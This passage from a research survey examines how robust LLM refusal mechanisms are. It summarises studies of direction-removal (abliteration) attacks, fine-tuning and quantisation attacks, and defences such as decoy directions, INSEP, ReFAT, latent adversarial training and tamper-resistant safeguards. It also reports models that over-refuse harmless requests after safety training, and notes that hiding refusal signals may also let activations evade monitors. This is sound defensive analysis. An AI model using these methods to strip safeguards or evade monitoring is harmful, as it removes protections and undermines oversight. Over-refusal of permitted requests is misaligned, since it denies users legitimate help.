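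Developers can also build safety into the data much earlier, during pretraining. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared six versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model. One was trained on unfiltered data and another only on text that a classifier rated safe. The other four added unsafe text rewritten as educational or cautionary material, and three of these also added tags that mark harmful content, examples of refusals, or both. The researchers gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after removing a direction.

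Before the removal, the version with rewritten text but no tags or refusals refused more harmful prompts than any other version, but it then lost many of those refusals. Adding either tags or refusals made this loss smaller, and adding both made it smallest. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several safety signals makes a model more robust than training it in a narrow style of refusal. However, none of their six versions added refusals alone, so the experiment gives stronger support for combining signals than for the claim about refusal style.

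Their method of finding the direction is a more serious problem. They first split the activations into harmful and harmless prompts and subtracted each group's average from that group. This removes the difference between the two averages, which Arditi and colleagues use as the refusal direction. The method then took the direction along which the remaining activations varied most, which may have little to do with refusal. Removing that direction did reduce refusal in several models. But if a version still refused afterward, its refusal may have been robust, or the method may have missed the direction that mattered.

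### Hiding the signal

Two recent designs protect refusal by making its direction hard to estimate, without adding a backup. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) modifies a small number of neurons so that harmful requests produce large false signals at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who compares harmful and harmless requests then mostly finds the decoys, and removing the decoys leaves the original refusal mechanism largely intact.

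The modification takes about two minutes on one graphics processor and requires no further training of the original weights. In six model families, it kept the success rate of ordinary direction removal below 10 per cent. But when an attacker estimated a new direction after each removal and kept the earlier ones removed, the success rate reached 65 per cent in Llama-3-8B.

Brugere and colleagues' own method, INSEP, uses training to make harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. It measures how far apart they are by

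*d* = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

If the averages are 4 units apart and each group has a variance of 1, *d* is 8. Moving the averages to 1 unit apart reduces *d* to 0.5. Other terms in the training loss preserve the model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests, so the model must still distinguish the two kinds of request, but in a way that subtracting averages does not reveal.

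After the refusal direction was removed from Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score was 0.80 without INSEP and 0.05 with it. INSEP caused little increase in over-refusal. Brugere and colleagues also combined harm under five attacks, answer quality and general knowledge into one score, where 1 is best. Across eight models, this combined score averaged 0.80 with INSEP, 0.47 with no defence and 0.39 with ReFAT. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model.

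Hiding a refusal signal differs from spreading it because refusal may still depend on a single mechanism, with no other to take over if an attacker finds it. In principle, fail-closed alignment should do better against an attacker who keeps searching, because its training repeatedly removes the refusal directions it has already found. But Muhamed and colleagues' repeated attack also succeeded on 58 per cent of requests against the best of the trained defences they compared. Coalson and Hong removed either one newly estimated direction or the ten from training, so their results don't show how well their models would withstand the removal of a series of new directions.

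## What happens in other neural networks trained to survive one kind of damage?

Language models trained to refuse even when parts of them are missing are recent, and researchers have tested them against only a few kinds of damage that their training did not simulate. Researchers have been training small image classifiers to work with missing neurons or disturbed images for well over a decade, and several groups have measured how well these networks handled kinds of damage they had not been trained for.

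### What dropout does to single units

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced ordinary dropout, which attention-head dropout is based on. Dropout switches off half of the units at a time to discourage co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in combination with several specific others. It was meant to improve accuracy on new data, and any resistance to damage was a side effect.

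Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, suspected that this resistance had a limit. A network can compensate for dropout by copying information to a few extra units, but training encourages only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. To test this, they trained small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, while dropping 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the units. Some networks learned from the correct labels and others from random labels, which a network can only memorise.

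The researchers then switched off more and more units. All the networks lost little accuracy until the fraction of units switched off reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks that had memorised random labels, which contain no general pattern to learn, soon failed. The others declined much more slowly, and at a similar pace whatever their dropout rate.

Dropout in one layer can also shift a network's dependence on single units to another layer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, studied a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Switching off a single unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 15 points on bedrooms and 23 on youth hostels. They then trained a version with dropout on half of the units in the fifth layer.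 Single fifth-layer units became much less critical to any one kind of place, but those in the fourth layer, which had no dropout, became more critical. Overall accuracy fell by 2 per cent. The result comes from one network design, but it is a direct observation of the shift.

### How many neurons can fail?

In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) point out that a network can spread its work over many neurons and still not be fault-tolerant. If it has the fewest neurons that can do its task, it cannot lose any of them. Tolerance comes from spare capacity, which they call over-provisioning.

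They calculated how much tolerance a given amount of spare capacity buys. Take a network with one layer, in which each neuron sends a value between 0 and 1 and the output is a weighted sum. The intact network is accurate to within *ε*′, the task requires accuracy within *ε*, and *w* is the largest weight. Losing a neuron changes the output by at most *w*, so the network can lose any *n* neurons as long as

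*n* ≤ (*ε* − *ε*′)/*w*

If the intact error is 0.02, the permitted error is 0.10 and the largest weight is 0.02, the network is guaranteed to stay within the permitted error after losing any four neurons. If one neuron has a weight of 0.5, the guaranteed number drops to zero. Doubling the number of neurons in the original network and halving every weight raises the guaranteed number to eight, which is the same share of the neurons as before. An evenly spread network needs a wider gap between its intact error and the permitted error to tolerate losing a larger share.

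In a deeper network, the error also passes through the later layers. If *f* neurons fail in layer *l* of *L*, the output changes by at most

*C* *f* *K*^(*L*−*l*) *w*(out) × (product of *N* *w* over the layers after *l*)

Here *C* is the largest value a neuron can send, *N* is the number of neurons in a layer, *w* is the largest weight coming into that layer, and *w*(out) is the largest weight going to the output. *K* is the steepness of the neurons, the most that a neuron's output can change when its input changes by 1. Ignoring the weights, three further layers shrink the error to an eighth if *K* = 0.5 and multiply it by eight if *K* = 2. In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) found that extra depth in small random networks reduced the damage from a failure when *K* was below 1 and increased it when *K* was above 1.

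Shallow slopes and small weights therefore protect a network, but they make it harder to train. A network with small weights needs more neurons to produce the same output. Networks with nearly flat neurons had not learned to read digits after far more than 1,000 passes through the data.

The formulas are useful because exhaustive testing is impractical. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested every combination of up to five lost neurons in a network with only 48, using 60,000 images, and this took about two months. They also found that networks trained with higher dropout rates changed their output less when neurons failed.

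Their worst-case formula assumes that the most important neurons fail. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) considered random failures instead in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*. Suppose each neuron has a 1 per cent chance of failing. If one neuron produces the whole output, the network loses everything one time in a hundred. If a hundred neurons contribute equally, the average loss is still 1 per cent, but the network has frequent small losses and rarely loses more than 3 per cent.

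This benefit depends on the failures being independent, so a common-cause failure would remove it. It also depends on the narrowest layer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a layer with too few neurons becomes a single point of failure, however wide the others are. In their experiments, networks coped better with random failures when they had wider layers or were trained with a dropout rate close to the failure rate they later faced.

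### Noise, fog and contrast

Tests on corrupted images give clearer evidence of new fragility. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained versions of the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained one version on images with random noise. For another they used adversarial training, which looks for the small change to each image that most increases the model's error, then trains on the changed image. For a third they used AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations. They then measured accuracy under 15 types of corruption at five severities.

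| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Contrast changes | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

Training on noise raised accuracy on noisy images by 24 points but lowered it by 18 points on foggy images and 25 points on images with altered contrast. Yin and colleagues attribute this to spatial frequency. Noise disturbs fine detail (high frequencies), so a model trained on it learns to ignore detail and rely on broad patterns of light and dark (low frequencies), which fog and contrast changes disturb. When the researchers added noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary model made less than half as many errors as either the model trained on noise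 or the one trained on adversarial images.

This looks like conservation of fragility, which also concerns frequencies, but nothing here requires total fragility to stay constant. Noise training raised average accuracy by six points. Adversarial training raised it by four points, but its average error was 8 per cent worse when each corruption's error rate was first divided by the ordinary model's.

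The frequency account also clearly fails in one case. Yin and colleagues trained a model on "fog noise" with the same mix of frequencies as fog. Its accuracy in the thickest real fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent, although it became more robust to other low-frequency disturbances. Training on simulated damage can evidently make a model less robust to the real damage, even when the two match by one measure. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that a model's sensitivity to particular frequencies varies with the data, the training method and the network's design, and that an extra term in the training loss can change this sensitivity and improve robustness.

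### What Tramèr and Boneh proved

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether one model can resist several kinds of deliberate attack. One kind, a diffuse attack, can alter every pixel in an image, but each only slightly. Another, a sparse attack, has a limit on the total change, so it can alter a few pixels a lot.

Their proof uses artificial data. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and the classifier must guess it from *d* + 1 numbers. The first number, *x*₀, equals *y* with some fixed probability, say 95 per cent. Each of the others is random, with an average of *ηy*, where *η* is small, and a variance of 1. Each of these is nearly useless alone, but their sum predicts *y* reliably. With *d* = 10,000 and *η* = 0.02, the sum averages 200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches *y* about 98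 per cent of the time.

A diffuse attack that shifts every number by 2*η*, or 0.04, turns an average sum of 200 into −200 but barely changes *x*₀, so a classifier that uses only *x*₀ survives it. A sparse attack with a total change of 2 can flip *x*₀ from 1 to −1 but moves the sum by at most 2, so a classifier that uses only the sum survives it.

No classifier can resist both attacks. When the diffuse attack reverses the weak clues of a +1 example, *x*₀ still usually indicates +1 but the weak clues indicate −1. When the sparse attack flips *x*₀ in a −1 example, *x*₀ and the weak clues indicate the same things with exactly the same probabilities. The classifier cannot tell the two cases apart, so gaining accuracy on one means losing as much on the other. Its error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, which is no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical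 result for diffuse attacks combined with small rotations and shifts of the image.

The theorem is exact, but it applies only to this data and to attacks of these sizes. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real images are much more complex than this data and may contain clues that survive both attacks.

### Training on several attacks at once

They therefore trained networks on real images, using either one attack or, for each image, whichever of two attacks did more harm. The table gives accuracy when the attacker can choose the more damaging attack for each image. The "no conflict" column shows the best possible result if one model could match the specialist trained on each attack. In the last column, the attacker divides the same budget between the two attacks and applies them together.

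| Images and attacks | Best model trained on one attack | Trained on both | No conflict | Trained on both, attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, diffuse and sparse | 53.1% | 61.1% | 66.2% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, diffuse and rotation | 8.7% | 65.7% | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, diffuse and rotation | 0.2% | 83.8% | 91.4% | 62.6% |

Joint training removed most of the loss but left a gap of five to eight points. Combined attacks are more worrying, because the jointly trained digit model lost another 21 points when a diffuse attack was mixed with a rotation, even though its training had covered each attack separately.

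On MNIST, joint training against diffuse attacks, sparse attacks and a third type between the two reached only about 50 per cent accuracy. The model had learned to discard faint pixel values, which does stop diffuse attacks but also left the other attacks used in training without a gradient to follow. Those attacks failed, so the model appeared robust, but attacks that did not need gradients broke it.

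Later researchers treated the remaining conflict partly as a problem of training technique. Tramèr and Boneh's method needs more computation with every attack added, so *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposed covering all the attacks over the course of training instead of using them all at every step. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) reported further gains from adjusting the weight given to each attack. In *S2O* (2026), adding a new regularisation method to joint training gave the best accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who can choose among three types of attack.

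However, the conflicts persist. *Generalist++* (2025) lists inconsistent robustness across attack types as a standing problem of adversarial training. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) took a model that already resisted diffuse attacks, trained it briefly against other types and recorded how its accuracy changed under each. The changes added up to a net loss of 0.355. Conflict between attacks can't explain all of this, because even training on pixel attacks initially lowered the model's robustness.

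It is less clear how much larger models or more data would help. Wider layers help a network survive lost neurons, but that is a different kind of damage. Tramèr and Boneh's joint models reached 100 per cent accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images, so they were large enough to fit both attacks and fell short only on new images. More data might narrow that gap, but Tramèr and Boneh did not test this. The 2026 record comes from ResNet-18, a small network by current standards.

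### When protection carries over

Robustness to lost parts and robustness to disturbed inputs seem largely separate. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) notes that modern networks may tolerate some internal faults and still fail on slightly altered images. Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, conclude that adversarial training lowers tolerance of internal faults. HOT would lead one to expect this trade-off, but they measured fault tolerance indirectly, by the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones. Morcos and colleagues provide some support for this measure. Among their 200 CIFAR-10 networks, the best on new images also withstood the loss of units better than the worst. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite evidence that networks which do well on new data are not always fault-tolerant.

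The two kinds of damage can also interact. Pravin, Martino and colleagues removed parameters from image classifiers while attacking the images, and found that removing some parameters improved accuracy under attack (*Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, 2023).

Training a network to withstand one kind of input disturbance often protects it against others, but not equally in both directions. Ordinary CIFAR-10 models got every image wrong under Tramèr and Boneh's diffuse attack. Training only on sparse attacks raised accuracy under the diffuse attack to 53 per cent, whereas training only on diffuse attacks raised accuracy under the sparse attack to about 19 per cent. Neither kind of training could have made the model worse against the other attack, because the ordinary model had no robustness to lose. Training on noise, however, reduced accuracy on foggy images, which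 the ordinary model had classified well.

Variety in training helps even with damage that the training leaves out. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment, yet training with it still raised accuracy under contrast changes from 82 to 95 per cent. It did worse than ordinary training on only one of the 15 corruptions, pixelation, by about two points. It was still less robust at some frequencies, and they advise researchers to search actively for the blind spots their own methods create.

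They also trained models on all the corruptions except one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training for 12 of the 13 corruptions they could test this way. The gain was 36 points for one type of noise, with other types of noise still in the training set. It was eight points for contrast changes and less than one for fog, which had no similarly close match in the training set.

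## What new weaknesses appear in language models whose refusal has been reorganised?

In image classifiers, training on noise improved accuracy on noisy pictures but reduced it on foggy ones. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations while the model learns to behave well, may be a parallel in language models. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, 2025) expected this training to spread refusal out, but it made refusal easier to capture with a single direction.

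### Disturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training applies the idea of adversarial training to the residual stream partway through the network instead of to an image. Let *f* be the layers before that point, *g* the layers after it, *x* a request and *y* the right answer. Training looks for the weights that minimise

Σ max *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *y*), with |*δ*| ≤ *ε*

The maximum gives the worst case over disturbances *δ* of size up to *ε*, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the right answer. This is intended to prepare the model for failures that nobody has an example of.

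Abbas and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model: the released version, one trained with disturbances to its input token vectors, and one trained with disturbances to the residual stream at the fourth layer. They estimated a refusal direction for each from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, removed it, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. They also tested directions from one model on another.

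| Model | Refusals left after removing its own direction | After removing the released model's direction | After removing the latent-trained model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Disturbed inputs | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Disturbed activations | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

They conclude that latent training made the model more resistant to directions from other models and less resistant to its own. The first claim holds, but the model trained on disturbed inputs resisted the released model's direction almost as well, so perhaps any retraining that shifts the direction a little makes an old estimate less accurate. The second claim is less certain because, although the latent-trained model was clearly less resistant to its own direction than the input-trained model, its 95 per cent confidence interval overlaps the released model's (13.7 to 20.1 against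 16.9 to 23.9).

In the last column, the latent-trained model's direction did the most damage to all three models, but the latent-trained model withstood it best. This suggests that the training gave anyone with a copy of the model a more effective direction to remove, rather than weakening refusal against a given direction. That direction also worked on the related models, halving the refusals left in the released version.

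The claim that refusal became more concentrated also needs qualifying. Abbas and colleagues split the differences between activations on harmful and harmless instructions into components and measured how much of the variation each explained. The first two together explained 54 per cent in the released model and 74 per cent after latent training. Most of the increase came from the second component, which grew from 5 to 20 per cent, while the first grew only from 49 to 54. One could equally say, then, that refusal had spread from one main component to two. The harmful and harmless instructions also differed in topic, which may account for part of the variation.

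Coalson and Hong compared defences on more models, and their results fit the same ordering. Direction removal succeeded about four times as often after training on disturbed activations as after training on disturbed inputs, though both kinds of training were much better than no defence.

### Worse than no defence

Training has moved a model's fragility elsewhere only if the trained model does worse against something than the original did. Brugere and colleagues found such a case when they retrained published defences and tested each against five classes of attack. They scored harm out of 1, and their results for Qwen2.5-7B include ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse without its refusal direction, and a later version of latent adversarial training.

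| Attack | Original model | ReFAT | Latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusal direction | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| A variant of direction removal | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Removing several directions | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Automated search for the best edit | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Supplying the start of the reply | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

ReFAT made the model slightly more robust to the damage it simulates but much less robust to three other attacks. The model's average harm score rose from 0.50 to 0.70, so it became more vulnerable overall. Latent training did not produce this trade-off in this model. In Llama-3.2-1B, it reduced the harm score to 0.003, but that model refused 86 per cent of harmless test requests.

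The ReFAT result is the clearest example of a language model's fragility moving elsewhere, but it depends on a single reimplementation by a group promoting a rival defence. A badly tuned copy of ReFAT could produce the same table, and Coalson and Hong had also struggled to reproduce the method's published results.

### Secure because it refuses everything

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, followed Mistral-7B through 500 steps of R2D2 training, rather than testing only the finished model. R2D2 maintains a pool of attack prompts and keeps improving them against the model as it learns. Lan and colleagues tested the model with a fixed set of attacks made in advance and, at three points in training, with new attacks made against the model at that stage.

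| Training step | Success of fixed attacks | Success of fresh attacks | Safe prompts refused | Clearly helpful answers to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 15% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 25% |

At step 50 the model looked perfectly secure, but it did not give even a partly helpful answer to any of 60 harmless requests. As it regained some usefulness, attacks began to succeed again, and the fixed set of old attacks missed most of this change. A developer who tested only with those old attacks at step 250 would have thought the model about twelve times as secure as it was.

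Lan and colleagues also tracked the direction that best controlled refusal without disturbing safe answers. It stayed in layers 23 and 24 until step 100, but had moved to the first layer by step 250. The effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions in use, stayed close to 1.24, so training had moved refusal without spreading it. In a comparison model given only ordinary fine-tuning on conversations, the directions rotated further (by up to 53 degrees, compared with 43), yet fixed attacks succeeded on 58 per cent of requests, so the amount of rotation is evidently a poor measure of protection.

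Removing directions suppresses refusal in most models, but it increased refusal in the late R2D2 model. At step 500, removing three directions cut the success of fixed attacks from 25 per cent to zero, but refusal of safe prompts rose from 23 to 97 per cent and clearly helpful answers fell from 25 to 3 per cent. The model's ability to answer harmless requests had come to depend on a very small part of its activations. This is also a single point of failure, although its loss makes the model useless rather than dangerous. The same edit had much less effect on the comparison model.

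R2D2 was not designed to spread refusal, and Lan and colleagues stress that their evidence comes from one model and one training run per method. Their results therefore can't show what fail-closed alignment or head dropout would do. But developers who judged any model by its attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks could easily miss both the over-refusal and the gap between old and fresh attacks.

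### How durable is a durable safeguard?

Some safeguards are designed to keep working even if an attacker who has the weights retrains the model. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined two of them using the developers' own released models. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise, and its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90 per cent of test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR is meant to stop a model from relearning knowledge useful for weapons, and its developers had claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of retraining.

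Qi and colleagues repeated the original test of RepNoise five times with the training examples in random order. At two of the three original settings, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as one that had never had the safeguard. TAR also failed in some repeated runs. Results also changed with different training software, slightly different settings, or a small change in the format of the test questions. Qi and colleagues compare a well-stated claim to the rating of a safe, which might certify that an expert with common tools would need more than 15 minutes to open it, but would not cover other tools or a longer attempt.

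Later work has found both kinds of gap. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, report that such defences, which researchers usually test against a fixed amount of retraining, erode when retraining continues. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used simpler, well-known classes of attack that involve no retraining, and raised success rates against the safeguarded models from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise calls resistance to retraining an incomplete notion of tamper resistance.

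None of this work concerns refusal that developers had deliberately spread. The neuron-silencing studies have the opposite gap, because they remove parts but leave out retraining. Kuo and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that protection against one class of attack carries over to the other.

### Compression, languages, long conversations and agents

The studies of head dropout, neuron silencing and fail-closed alignment don't appear to report tests on compressed copies of their models, in long conversations or in agentic tasks. They also don't seem to test whether a finished model still refuses after further fine-tuning on ordinary data. The nearest evidence comes from models whose refusal happens to be more or less spread out.

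The evidence on compression mildly favours spreading refusal across a model's components. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache as it writes, and operators often round these numbers to save memory. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the cache in eleven models and counted the refusals that turned into compliance. They also rounded one layer at a time to locate refusal. In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding the first layer alone removed 69 per cent of refusals, whereas in Mistral-7B, rounding any one of twelve layers removed more than 10 per cent. When the whole cache was rounded to four bits per number, Qwen lost 90 per cent of its refusals and Mistral lost 15 per cent.

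Xu and colleagues conclude that concentrated refusal collapses suddenly and spread refusal degrades gradually, but spread refusal can also collapse suddenly. Gemma-2-9B, which they class as concentrated, did collapse suddenly, losing almost none of its refusals when rounded to three bits but 92 per cent at two. However, it tolerated more rounding than Mistral. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 study, removing 30 components that seemed critical to safety did no more harm than removing 30 at random, which suggests that refusal was spread. Yet refusal dropped sharply when pruning went from 30 to 50 per cent of the weights.

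Spreading refusal across layers made it harder to repair. Xu and colleagues could often restore refusal by leaving a single layer unrounded if that layer carried most of it. When refusal was spread over many layers, repairs to single layers failed and the model needed a combination of measures.

Their test of conversations with several turns covers the same two models. At four bits, Qwen lost 75 per cent of its refusals and Mistral lost none. Since Qwen had already lost 90 per cent on single requests, its loss here is probably due more to rounding than to conversation. Software that condenses earlier text into a few vectors poses another risk in long conversations. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that harmful prompts condensed in this way no longer activated the refusal direction in two models, and that their internal representations resembled those of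 prompts the models would answer. Spreading refusal across more components may not help if the early signs of harm never reach them.

A similar failure seems to occur when the language changes. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model for Indian languages that often complies with requests it refuses in English when they are made in a less widely used language. Its internal direction for harm was nearly the same in both languages (a cosine of about 0.9), so it still detected the harm. Spreading refusal with English examples might not close that gap, and some jailbreaks still got past ReFAT by switching language.

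There is even less evidence about agents. Rodríguez and colleagues found that partly different neurons carry the harm signal when a model calls tools. This is a reason to test agents separately, but it isn't evidence about models whose refusal has been spread across components.

Spreading refusal across a model's components also doesn't guarantee that it will be robust at the start of a reply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes small models in which no single head or attention layer mattered to refusal, but which were fragile at that one position.

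### Can developers still inspect and correct it?

Suppose a model has three refusal signals, any of which triggers refusal above 1, and a harmless question about killing weeds produces 1.2 on each. If the developer lowers one signal to 0.8, the model still refuses because the other two remain above 1. The developer has to lower all three, just as an attacker would, whereas a model with a single signal would need only one adjustment.

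Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, come closest to testing this. They trained three models to refuse using three methods: imitating sample answers, imitating answers with written reasoning, and preference training. After preference training, Gemma-2-9B's refusal was spread evenly over the components they measured. None of the direct or disguised harmful requests from one test succeeded, but the model also refused about 31 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Adjusting its most influential attention head didn't help. Adjusting the whole residual stream along the refusal direction at several layers cut these mistaken refusals to 20.4 per cent, while attack success rose only marginally and general knowledge scores stayed steady.

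The researchers could still correct this model because its many parts wrote to a direction they could find and adjust. Refusal that is spread over several directions should be harder to correct this way, but nobody seems to have tested this on a fail-closed model.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a trilemma in which no method they studied spread refusal across the model, kept it separate from other abilities, and let small edits correct it all at once. Their experiments don't show that spreading refusal makes small edits fail. Small edits also failed in Llama-3.1-8B after imitation training, where one head had by far the largest effect and adjusting it made the model repeat itself endlessly.

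Developers can also limit over-refusal during training, as Coalson and Hong tried to do with borderline harmless examples, so reorganised refusal may mainly hinder quick fixes made after training.

Reorganising refusal may also make it harder to inspect. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a method for preserving refusal while a customer fine-tunes a model, locates a small region of activations that controls refusal and then tracks it. It would have less to track if refusal had no such region. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that even an ordinary model can have several sets of parts that support refusal, and that their make-up drifts during safety training. An inspector who finds one set can't assume that it is the only one, or that it will still be there later. Methods that hide the refusal direction from attackers could also hide it from monitors. Brugere and colleagues cite evidence that training can reshape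 activations to evade internal classifiers while behaviour stays the same.

None of these studies measured how much worse a monitor performs on a model with deliberately spread refusal. A monitor can also get round the problem by detecting harm instead of refusal and by reading thousands of activations at once. Cao and colleagues' simple classifier still recognised harmful requests almost perfectly in models that had begun to answer them.

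The other possible weakness is entanglement, in which refusal shares so much with other abilities that changing those abilities damages it. Some models do seem to be entangled. When Nguyen and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards refusal, its accuracy on general knowledge fell to zero, from 35.5 per cent in the imitation-trained version and 28.5 per cent in the preference-trained version. But refusal was concentrated in the imitation-trained version and diffuse in the preference-trained one, and in Gemma, where it was spread most evenly, accuracy barely moved. These results count against a simple link between spreading and entanglement. A direct test would put spread and unspread versions of one model through the same benign fine-tuning, as Cao and colleagues did with ordinary models, and compare how much refusal each version retains.

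The argument for accepting these weaknesses is that a safeguard that is easy to locate is easy to remove. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, call localisation a "double-edged sword" for this reason. They trained models to refuse with 8,000 key neurons silenced and a random 15 per cent of the others switched off. In Qwen2.5-7B, their strongest neuron-removal attack then succeeded on 3 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 78 per cent after ordinary safety training. Entangling refusal with a model's other abilities can also help, because an attacker who removes refusal then damages those abilities too. Coalson and Hong found this when they removed neurons from their fail-closed models.

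The strength of the reply depends on who can edit the model. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, only its staff can adjust a compact refusal mechanism, so being easy to correct is mostly an advantage. Once the weights are public, an attacker can make the same adjustment in reverse to weaken refusal.

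## Do the theories of robustness trade-offs apply to a trained language model?

Highly optimised tolerance (HOT) applies fairly well to safety training, but it gives no reason to expect that spreading refusal over more parts makes a model fragile. In HOT, fragility comes from tuning a design to a particular set of hazards. Bode's feedback theorem and a later result about networks apply less well, because they concern systems that a language model only partly resembles.

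### From firebreaks to refusals

The forest model is hard to apply to a language model, because there is no map on which one attack lies next to another. Manning and colleagues describe a version of HOT that doesn't need a map, because the designer divides protection among categories of hazard instead of places. In this version, most of the theory's terms have a counterpart in safety training.

| Term in HOT | In the forest | In safety training |
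|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Sparks, more common in some places than others | The attacks or internal damage that developers simulate, and how often each appears |
| Limited resource | Empty sites | The helpfulness that developers are willing to give up |
| Loss | Trees burned | Harmful answers |
| Optimiser | A planner, or natural selection | Training, which adjusts the weights to lower a measured loss |
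| Design flaw | A stray tree in a firebreak | A mislabelled example, or a topic missing from the training data |

The resource is the hardest of these to identify, and HOT depends on it being scarce. Fail-closed alignment restricts its use through the setting *λ*, which penalises departures from the original model's behaviour on harmless requests. When Coalson and Hong raised *λ* from 0 to 2 in Gemma-2-2B, compliance with harmless requests rose from 41 to 94.5 per cent, while average jailbreak success rose only from 0.1 to 1.8 per cent. There was a trade-off between protection and helpfulness, but the model could keep nearly all of both.

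Adjustable weights don't seem to be scarce either. Coalson and Hong repeated the training on two models with a method that trains added weights equal to about 5 per cent of the model's size. Jailbreak success and general accuracy stayed within about 0.6 points of the results from full training, and the models complied with more harmless requests. If protection needs so few weights, developers may not have to weaken one defence to strengthen another, and HOT would then predict only a mild trade-off.

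Sparks land in a forest by chance, but someone attacking a language model looks for its weakest place. In the two-region example, an attacker who always struck the less protected region would do twice as much damage to the "optimal" design as to the even split. Tuning a design to how often each part was hit in the past therefore suits a model under attack less well than it suits a forest.

### Tuning and spreading are different things

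When sparks were equally likely to fall anywhere, Carlson and Doyle's planner and the evolving forests of Zhou and colleagues both produced a regular grid of firebreaks. Under HOT, a designer who has no idea where the next hazard will strike should therefore spread protection evenly.

However, the spread has to be even across hazards, and spreading refusal evenly across attention heads achieves this only when the hazard is the loss of a head. The heads are then like the sites of the forest, and a model that relies on all of them equally has no weak spot. For jailbreaks, the spread has to be even across kinds of prompt, and a model that relies equally on a thousand heads could still recognise harmful requests only in English.

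A safeguard spread across components therefore resembles a HOT system only if training tuned it to a narrow set of attacks or ablations. Random head dropout simulates a wide range of damage to heads, so it is close to the generalist design for that hazard. ReFAT is closer to the specialist design because it prepares a model to lose one refusal direction. One reimplementation of it showed new weaknesses, as HOT would lead us to expect. Mask2Shield is also narrow, since it targets particular neurons, but its models resisted searches that training had not used, so narrow tuning does not always leave a model exposed.

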